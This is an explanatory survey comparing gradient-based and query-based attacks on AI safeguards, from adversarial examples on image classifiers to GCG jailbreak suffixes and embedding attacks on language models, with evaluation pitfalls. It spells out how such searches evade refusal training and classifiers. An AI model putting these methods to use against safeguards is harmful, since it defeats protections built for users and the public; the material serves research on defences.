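# White-box gradient access and black-box query access in attacks on AI safeguards

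## How much an attacker can see of a safeguard

An AI safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent. Some people attack safeguards to misuse the model, and others to find its weak points before it is misused. An attacker has white-box access if they have the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute with them. Someone who has downloaded a model has this access and can read and alter every weight. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and observe some form of output, as a customer of a hosted chatbot does. White-box access may make an attacker far stronger, depending on whether they use the weights to search for a better prompt or change the weights themselves.

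### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training, one of the two main kinds of safeguard, is part of how a developer makes the model. After teaching the model to continue text from the internet, the developer trains it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists both kinds of further training as ways to curb harmful outputs in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The model then declines certain requests, and its refusals come from the same weights as its other answers.

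A classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are language models, fine-tuned on artificial examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The input classifier checks the whole prompt. As the main model writes its answer, the output classifier estimates after each piece of text how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that score passes a threshold. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an attacker can have the model disguise a harmful answer so that it looks harmless on its own. It also uses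 probes, which are small detectors that read the main model's internal states.

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, citing the International AI Safety Report, reports that developers commonly stack these layers. An attacker can have different access to each layer of the same system. Refusal training comes with a downloaded model, while a hosted classifier stays on the developer's servers. A customer of a guarded service may see all of the main model's text but learn only whether the classifier intervened.

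### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Inside the computer each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this list by a table of learned numbers picks out one row of the table, the token's embedding. The model's layers transform the embeddings step by step, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. At the end comes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token:

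pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random.

The model processes a whole conversation as a single sequence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only special marker tokens, and nothing in the architecture, separate the developer's instructions from the user's request and from any web page or email the model has fetched. An attacker can therefore use text in two ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who writes an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, to divert it from its user's task, and the user is often the victim.

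### Two gradients

Training and attacking both use the same piece of calculus. It begins with a loss, a single number for how far the model's output is from some wanted output. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a target text y:

L(x, w) = −log p(y | x, w)

The loss L depends on the input x and on all the weights, w, so it has two gradients. The input gradient, ∂L/∂x, lists the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input changes, with the weights held fixed. The weight gradient, ∂L/∂w, lists the corresponding rates for the weights, with the input held fixed.

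A toy detector shows the difference between input gradients and weight gradients. Suppose its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights 3 and −1 and inputs 2 and 5, so s = 1. The input gradient of s is the weights, (3, −1), so lowering x₁ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3. The weight gradient is the inputs, (2, 5), so lowering w₂ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.5. An attacker can follow the input gradient to produce a message that evades the detector, or follow the weight gradient to change the detector itself, which affects how it scores every later message.

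Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual recipe for searching over inputs, in this case images:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalize(∂L/∂xᵢ))

The loss measures the classifier's error on the true label, so the attacker changes the image to increase it. α sets the length of each step, and Proj moves the image back within the allowed distance of the original whenever a step takes it too far. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step length.

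Searching over text inputs with gradients is harder than searching over weights, which can be changed in small steps, because a small step away from one token doesn't land on another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient-based search method, handles this by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors that represent the tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate how each possible token swap would change the loss, then tests a selection of swaps and keeps the best.

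### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which broke twelve published defences, sorts attackers into three groups. White-box attackers know the model's architecture and weights, observe its internal states and can compute gradients "with respect to the inputs or parameters". Black-box attackers with logits send queries and get back a score for every possible token. Generation-only attackers also send queries but get back only the finished text.

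The scheme is a good start, but its strongest and weakest groups are too broad. The white-box group includes both gradients, which give an attacker quite different powers. Attackers in the weakest group can still read the model's text, but some attackers see only whether the system blocked them, and others see nothing. Splitting the groups gives six levels.

| Level | What one interaction reveals | Typical holder |
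|---|---|---|
| Editing weights | The weight gradient, then the behaviour of an altered model | The developer; anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and modify |
| Reading weights and gradients | Every activation and logit, and the input gradient | The same people; a few outside auditors |
| Score access | Output with probabilities or confidence scores | Customers of programming interfaces that return probabilities |
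| Text-only access | The generated text | Ordinary users of hosted chatbots |
| One-bit access | Blocked or not blocked | Users of a classifier-guarded service, with respect to the classifier |
| No queries | Nothing before the attack itself | Someone who plants instructions on a web page for an AI agent they cannot test |

Each level of access gives an attacker much more information than the one below it. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a generated token carries at most about 17 bits, while full score access returns 100,000 numbers at every position. If the attacker is searching for a string of 20 tokens, a single gradient computation returns two million rates of change, one for each possible token in each position. These counts don't measure how useful the numbers are. The rates are exact only for tiny changes, so they only approximate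 the effect of replacing one token with another.

Commercial classifiers give outside attackers one bit of information per query, which is whether the query was refused. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, accessed the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, by querying the model and recording refusals. An attacker who cannot query the target at all usually prepares the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised for.

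The levels of access also don't follow a strict order. NIST counts both open weights and public fine-tuning services as "model control", although customers of a fine-tuning service change the weights without seeing them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Few auditors get that much access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. Outside evaluators who check a leading model before its release may therefore see less of it than a hobbyist sees of a downloaded model.

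Many authors call any access between white-box and black-box "grey-box", but they define it differently. Charnock and colleagues use the term for limited access to internals, such as activations or log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access a business has when it runs someone else's model, which includes the logs and prompts but not the weights. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Because the definitions vary, it is safer to state what the attacker receives.

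### The enemy knows the system

How much an attacker knows about a defence's design is separate from how much access they have to it. An attacker with text-only access may have read the paper that explains the classifier, and one who has all the weights may not know how they were trained. Hofer and colleagues separate knowledge from access in their experiments. Even their black-box attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and the tools it can call. They also vary whether the attacker knows the exact task that the user will set.

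The assumption that attackers know the design comes from cryptography. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it, which means that all the security should lie in the key. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Any secret may get out, so a designer should rely on few secrets and be able to replace them quickly, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

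*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) extends the principle to machine learning, even when the attacker has only black-box access. The paper allows a defender to keep some secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Fresh randomness for each query meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a large language model do not fit the first condition well, since a developer whose weights leak cannot cheaply train a new set.

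If a defence holds against people who do not know how it works, the result may reflect only their ignorance. Random testing cannot replace an informed attacker, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure in a system that fails once in a billion inputs. They therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence. An old attack on its default settings does not count, even if it did well against earlier defences.

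Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. This holds because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra access and use a black-box method. But surviving a gradient search does not guarantee that a defence will survive a search that only sends queries. Tramèr and colleagues found cases in which query-based methods worked better when the loss was hard to differentiate.

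### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which it gets the behaviour it seeks. A universal jailbreak must meet a stricter standard, because one attack has to work across many harmful requests without anyone redoing it for each. Sharma and colleagues also require detailed and specific answers, since a non-expert carrying out a long technical process needs reliable help at every step. They asked recruited attackers to get answers to ten questions, and counted a report only if it covered all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

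Attack success rates from different papers are mostly not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which a new method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The study drew 392 responses to each request for the new method and picked the most promising one, but drew only one response for GCG. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 98% when p = 0.01 and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

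An attack's query budget is the number of queries it needs or may use. In its standard setting, GCG tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, a total of 256,000 evaluations for one short string. Running them on a local copy takes some computing time, but a customer whose provider bans suspicious accounts might be banned before finishing.

Another model, called the judge, normally classifies each attack as a success or a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In their example, half of all attacks succeed on each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, it recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 0.60. On the other, the figures are 76% and 16%, so it reports 0.46. Hofer and colleagues avoid this problem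 by checking what the agent did, for instance whether it sent the attacker's email, but that works only where an attack leaves such a trace.

The requests also vary. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

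Comparisons between levels of access are most useful when one team has run both attacks on the same model, with the same requests, budget and judge. Even then, the results can be biased in favor of gradient searches. These searches tend to produce strings of gibberish, which may draw confused replies from a model, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some such replies for successes.

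## Gradient and query attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first measured the value of gradients carefully on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. An attacker creates an adversarial example by changing a correctly classified picture so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong class and is harder. Image classifiers are convenient to study because pixel values can change in small steps and the label shows whether an attack worked. Most of the classic measurements date from 2014 to 2020 and use three collections of pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

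### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by

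Σ wᵢ · ε · sign(wᵢ) = ε Σ |wᵢ|

If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the score changes by εmn. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If the average weight size m and the change to each input ε are both 0.01, an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move the score by εmn, or about 15. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about εm√n, or 0.04, when the weights are all about the same size. Knowing the signs therefore makes the same small changes √n times as effective, or about 388 times for this picture.

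A deep network is not linear, but an attacker can treat it as linear close to the current picture and use the input gradient in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient computation. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple one-layer classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test pictures and made a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. People can still read digits changed this much, because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank. Training the deeper network on pictures with random noise of the same size reduced its error rate on adversarial examples only to 86.2%.

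Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. It found that a picture and its adversarial version usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack still works, but a gradient computed at the original picture becomes less accurate as the attacker changes the picture.

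### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test. It is the same image search that Tramèr and colleagues describe, but it starts from a random picture within ε of the original at every pixel. Each step shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. The attacker repeats the search from other random pictures and keeps the best result.

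The extra steps are barely necessary against an ordinary network. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, cut the accuracy of one MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Extra steps matter more against networks that have undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven smaller steps and 45.8% under twenty. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and tested the resulting pictures on the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. Using the target's own weights therefore raised the error rate from about 36% to 50%.

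A gradient search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs, projected gradient descent, from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were all close together, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Projected gradient descent is still in general use, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

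### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker with score access can measure the gradient by experiment. They change one input by a small amount h, query the classifier again and divide the change in the loss by h:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. With the toy detector s = 3x₁ − x₂, the input (2, 5) scores 1 and (2.1, 5) scores 1.3, so the attacker estimates the slope as 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, which is the first weight. A smaller h gives a more accurate slope until rounding and noise become large relative to the difference in scores.

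This finite-difference method takes one query for each colour value of each pixel, plus one for the unchanged picture. A 224 by 224 colour picture therefore takes 150,529 queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives a figure of 268,204 for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes larger pictures. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent on that classifier would need more than five million queries. A white-box attacker gets each gradient from one backward pass through the network.

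A black-box attacker needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. *Prior Convictions* tested this by giving a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input coordinates and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, the attack caused errors on more than 60% of ImageNet images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of the signs were correct overall, compared with 50% if all of them were random.

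Random directions provide a rough estimate cheaply. Instead of testing inputs one at a time, the attacker shifts all of them at once in a random direction u and measures the slope along it. After doing this for k directions, they average the directions, weighting each by its slope. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a version called natural evolution strategies:

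g ≈ (1 / 2kσ) Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ

F is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and σ is a small step. Each direction requires two queries. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with the estimate g in place of the true gradient.

Near a given picture, a step along a gradient estimated from k random directions moves the score about √k times as far as a random step of the same length, provided k is much smaller than the number of inputs, d. A step along the exact gradient moves it about √d times as far. For the 224 by 224 picture, an estimate from 50 directions takes 100 queries and moves the score about 7 times as far as a random step. The full gradient takes about 150,000 queries and moves it about 388 times as far.

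According to optimisation theory, an attacker without gradients generally needs about d times as many steps on a smooth function of d variables, even when choosing directions at random. The progress from a well-chosen step is proportional to the square of the slope in that direction, and a random direction captures on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, trace the theory of estimating gradients from function values. Nesterov and Spokoiny, among others, showed that two function values per estimate give faster convergence than one, and Duchi and colleagues established the optimal rates for two-point estimates on convex (bowl-shaped) functions.

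Attacks on image classifiers need far fewer queries than this penalty suggests, because the attacker only has to push the image into a wrong class, not minimize a loss, and because image gradients are partly predictable. *Prior Convictions* proves that natural evolution strategies are close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, then improves on them by using two known patterns. Successive gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good start for the next. Neighbouring pixels also have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries, these two additions cut the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117.

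### Searching without a gradient

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, raising or lowering each colour by ε. It then picks a random square, shifts the colours inside it to the edge of the allowed range and queries the classifier. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

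Squares work well because most image networks first apply small square filters across the picture, and a solid square fills as many of these filters as possible. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries on one ImageNet network rose from 73 to 339. On another, the median attack needed only one query because the initial stripes alone fooled the network. General knowledge of how such networks are built can therefore make up for much of the lack of gradient access.

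The number of queries an attack needs depends on how much the classifier reveals in each reply. Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on the same classifier and needed a median of 11,550 queries when it returned all the class probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. In the last case, they made 50 random variations of a picture and used the share that received the target label as a substitute score. Each measurement therefore took 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the increase.

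Some of the white-box figures for comparison come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The paper's gradient attack reached 100% targeted success on Inception v3, even though a defence randomly resized and padded each picture first. In the table, ε is 0.05 for the query attacks on Inception v3, 0.031 for the gradient attack on it and 0.3 for MNIST.

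| Target | Attack | Attacker sees | Success | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, targeted | Gradient descent, with the defence in place | Weights and gradients | 100% | 100 to 10,000 gradient steps |
| Inception v3, targeted | Natural evolution strategies | All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 queries (median) |
| Inception v3, targeted | Natural evolution strategies | Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 queries (median) |
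| Inception v3, targeted | Natural evolution strategies with substitute score | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million queries (median) |
| Inception v3, untargeted | Natural evolution strategies | Scores | 77.8% | 1,735 queries (average) |
| Inception v3, untargeted | Square Attack | Scores | 99.7% | 197 queries (average) |
| Hardened MNIST network, untargeted | Projected gradient descent | Weights and gradients | 10.7% | 2,000 gradient steps |
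| Hardened MNIST network, untargeted | Square Attack | Scores | 11.75% | Up to 1 million queries |

Against ordinary classifiers, an attacker who sees only the model's scores succeeds almost as often as one with gradients. The hardened MNIST network resists both kinds of attack. On that network, Square Attack did slightly better than projected gradient descent but used up to 500 times as many evaluations. The best white-box attack on it at the time reached 11.87%. Different teams ran these experiments under different limits, so small differences between the rows mean little. Only the three targeted query attacks on Inception v3 share a team and a model, but the label-only figure comes from 100 images instead of 1,000.

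Query counts also determine whether an attack is practical. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial classifier. At that rate, the median targeted attack would cost about $28 if the classifier returned full probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so the first attack would take about six minutes and the second about 25 hours. A provider that monitors for large numbers of similar queries could stop the longer attack.

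### Attacks that see only the label

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which works directly with labels. It starts with a picture that the network misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original image. At each step, the attack tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the picture is still misclassified, the attack also tries a small move towards the original, and it undoes any move that brings back the correct label. The boundary between the two labels is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of the sideways moves should succeed. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

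On three ImageNet networks, Brendel and colleagues found that the final mean squared change from the Boundary Attack was 1.25 to 1.5 times that of the best gradient attack they tried, and smaller than that of another well-known gradient attack. An attacker willing to make many queries can therefore get nearly as close to the original image while seeing only labels. Chen and colleagues, however, considered the number of queries too large for real-world use. They blamed the rejected moves, which use up queries but contribute nothing to the search.

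Their own attack, HopSkipJump, learns from both outcomes. It uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary, and then queries B random pictures very close to that point:

g ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

The value of φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, u_b is a random direction, and δ is a small distance. About half the pictures fall on each side of the boundary, and the average of the directions, each multiplied by its φ, points from the correct class towards the wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks. The method fails far from the boundary because every query returns the same label, so the attack runs another binary search after each step to return to the boundary.

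*Back in Black* (2021) compares published attacks and reports that HopSkipJump outperforms the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries on several defended MNIST classifiers. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by not searching for the boundary's exact location. To compare two directions, it moves the same distance along both and checks which one changes the label.

### When the gradient misleads

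White-box attacks sometimes do worse than black-box ones. A defence may round every pixel value before classifying the picture. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an attacker who follows it gets nowhere. The classifier behind the rounding step can be as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient and describe three causes, each with its own remedy:

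- *Shattered gradients* come from steps such as rounding that have no useful slope. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that change the picture or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long chains of computation, for instance when a defence repeatedly cleans up the picture before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

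Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training and held up as claimed.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep a CIFAR-10 classifier 80% accurate under white-box attack. But adversarial examples prepared on a different model brought the accuracy down to 67%. This should have been a warning, because a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is probably failing to optimise. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation for the backward pass, which is lower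 than the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

A query attack also beat gradient attacks on a defence that nobody had designed to hide its gradients. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tested it with attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which they set at 2.5. Projected gradient descent left the network 69.2% accurate after a single run and 36.0% accurate after 100 restarts. Square Attack left it 2.4% accurate with no more than 10,000 queries, so testing only with gradients would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

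Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses, or the attack's success rate stays below 100% even when the attacker can change the picture without limit. These checks are useful, but passing them does not prove a defence sound. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues used published techniques to circumvent all thirteen of the newer defences they studied, nearly all of which their developers had tested with adaptive attacks.

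## Why gradients help less against language models

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one part in 255 but can change text only by whole tokens. A language model's input gradients are therefore only a rough guide to which tokens to try, and researchers disagree about how much better they are than guessing.

### How GCG works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, an attack on chatbots with refusal training. The attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, which GCG rewrites one token at a time.

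The search needs a loss, but the attacker doesn't know in advance how a harmful answer would be worded. GCG therefore targets only the opening of the answer, a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The loss is the usual negative log probability of that phrase. A model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The phrase has to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject to something harmless.

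Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors of the suffix, which gives one number for each of about two million possible swaps.
2. For each position, the attacker shortlists the 256 tokens for which the gradient predicts the largest fall in the loss. The shortlist contains 5,120 swaps in total.
3. The attacker picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each altered suffix to measure its loss exactly.
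4. The attacker keeps the altered suffix with the lowest measured loss and starts the next round from it.

The search is greedy. It takes the best swap of each round without looking ahead, even if all 512 make the loss worse.

A standard GCG run needs 256,000 loss measurements but only 500 gradient computations. Each gradient computation takes about three times as much computing as a loss measurement, so gradients account for less than 1% of the total. The gradient only narrows two million possible swaps to 5,120, and the rest of GCG is a query attack run on the attacker's own machine.

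GCG worked far better than the automated attacks before it. To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. When tested on 100 new requests, the suffix succeeded on 98% of them against Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, and on 84% against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Much of this success comes from how GCG searches using the gradient. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses similar gradients, and Zou and colleagues let it test the same number of swaps. But AutoPrompt chooses one position at the start of each round and tries swaps only there, while GCG tries swaps at every position. In tests of whether each method could make Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded for 57% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 3%.

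### Tokens are far apart

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, show what GCG's ranking means geometrically. Let e be the embedding of the current token and eᵥ the embedding of a possible replacement. Ranking the swaps by gradient is the same as ranking them by this estimate:

L(eᵥ) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (eᵥ − e)

Gradient-based attacks estimate how replacing a token will change the loss by extending the slope at the current token in a straight line to the new one. This estimate can be wrong because the new token may be far from the current one, and the loss can curve between them.

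A toy example in which each token's embedding is a single number shows the problem. Suppose the loss is L(e) = (e − 1)² and the current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The attacker can replace it with a token at 0.9 or one at 3.

| Replacement | Change predicted by the gradient, −2e | True change, e² − 2e |
|---|---|---|
| Token at 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.99 |
| Token at 3 | −6 | +3 |

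The token at 0.9 is nearly perfect, since the loss is lowest at 1. The token at 3 would quadruple the loss, yet the gradient ranks it first. The straight-line estimate leaves out the term e², which grows with the square of the distance, so it is least reliable for distant tokens. The predicted gain also grows in proportion to distance, so the ranking tends to put those same tokens at the top.

GCG can correct this mistake by measuring the loss exactly. Running the model once on each option gives losses of 0.01 and 4, so the attacker picks the right token, provided that it made the shortlist. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of tokens that models fail to repeat correctly, argues that GCG and AutoPrompt need large batches of measurements to make up for bad predictions. Its own search uses the linear estimate only for the 32 tokens nearest to the current one. Xu and colleagues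 instead change the ranking. They first keep the tokens that lie in the right direction, whatever their distance, and then consider how far each one would move the embedding.

### Openings, answers and retokenisation

Even a perfect search for the target opening might not produce a jailbreak. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, point out that a model can give the opening and then refuse. Xu and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the model continues past the opening but writes something harmless. For example, it may give a function a dangerous name and then write safe code for it. Because the attacker is minimising a proxy, the loss can approach zero without the model giving a harmful answer.

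Attackers optimise for a short, fixed opening and hope that the rest of the answer follows. Optimising the whole answer for harmfulness would be better, but *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains why this takes much more computation. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes through the network, and the gradient calculation has to go back through all of them. A fixed target takes a single pass, because the attacker already knows every token in it and the model can score them all together.

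Retokenisation can also make gradients less useful. The search works on tokens, but the attacker has to deliver text, which the target system may divide into different tokens. For example, if the search settles on the adjacent tokens "un" and "able", the system may tokenise the text as the single token "unable", which has its own embedding and a different effect. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate that changed when they converted it to text and back. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that an injection would survive the data formats through which an agent reads emails and files. These filters can remove swaps selected using the gradient.

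### Robust models or weak attacks?

Before GCG, safety training seemed to help language models resist text attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested two of the strongest methods of the time, letting each insert 30 tokens into a chat to make the model produce toxic words. ARCA searches through tokens directly, while GBDA optimises a smooth mixture of tokens. When the inserted tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases against GPT-2, which had no safety training, and in 8% against Vicuna, which had some. GBDA succeeded in 16% and 1% of cases, respectively.

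These figures could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but it may close a bracket if the text before the name opened one. For each of many such phrases, the researchers tried up to a million preceding texts and recorded the rarest next token that any of them produced. Each attack then had to find a text that produced the same token. ARCA solved only 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

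Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. These models turn a picture into embeddings and pass them to an ordinary language model, so an attacker can run projected gradient descent on the pixels. Within 500 steps, this made all four models tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. Two of the four were versions of Mini GPT-4, which contains an unchanged copy of Vicuna. The comparison with text attacks is imperfect, because a picture gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do. Still, the result showed that Vicuna's training had not removed the harmful behaviour, and the team conjectured that a better text attack would also elicit it. GCG did so the same year, getting Vicuna-7B to answer 99 of 100 harmful requests with a separate suffix for each.

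Attacks on embeddings avoid the restriction to whole tokens without using images. Someone running an open-weight model can feed it any embedding they like, including ones that match no token. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Ten steps of projected gradient descent succeeded on 35.6% of the requests against Qwen3-4B, 49.3% against Llama-2-7B and 72.1% against Qwen2.5-3B. On the two Qwen models, this took about two seconds per request.

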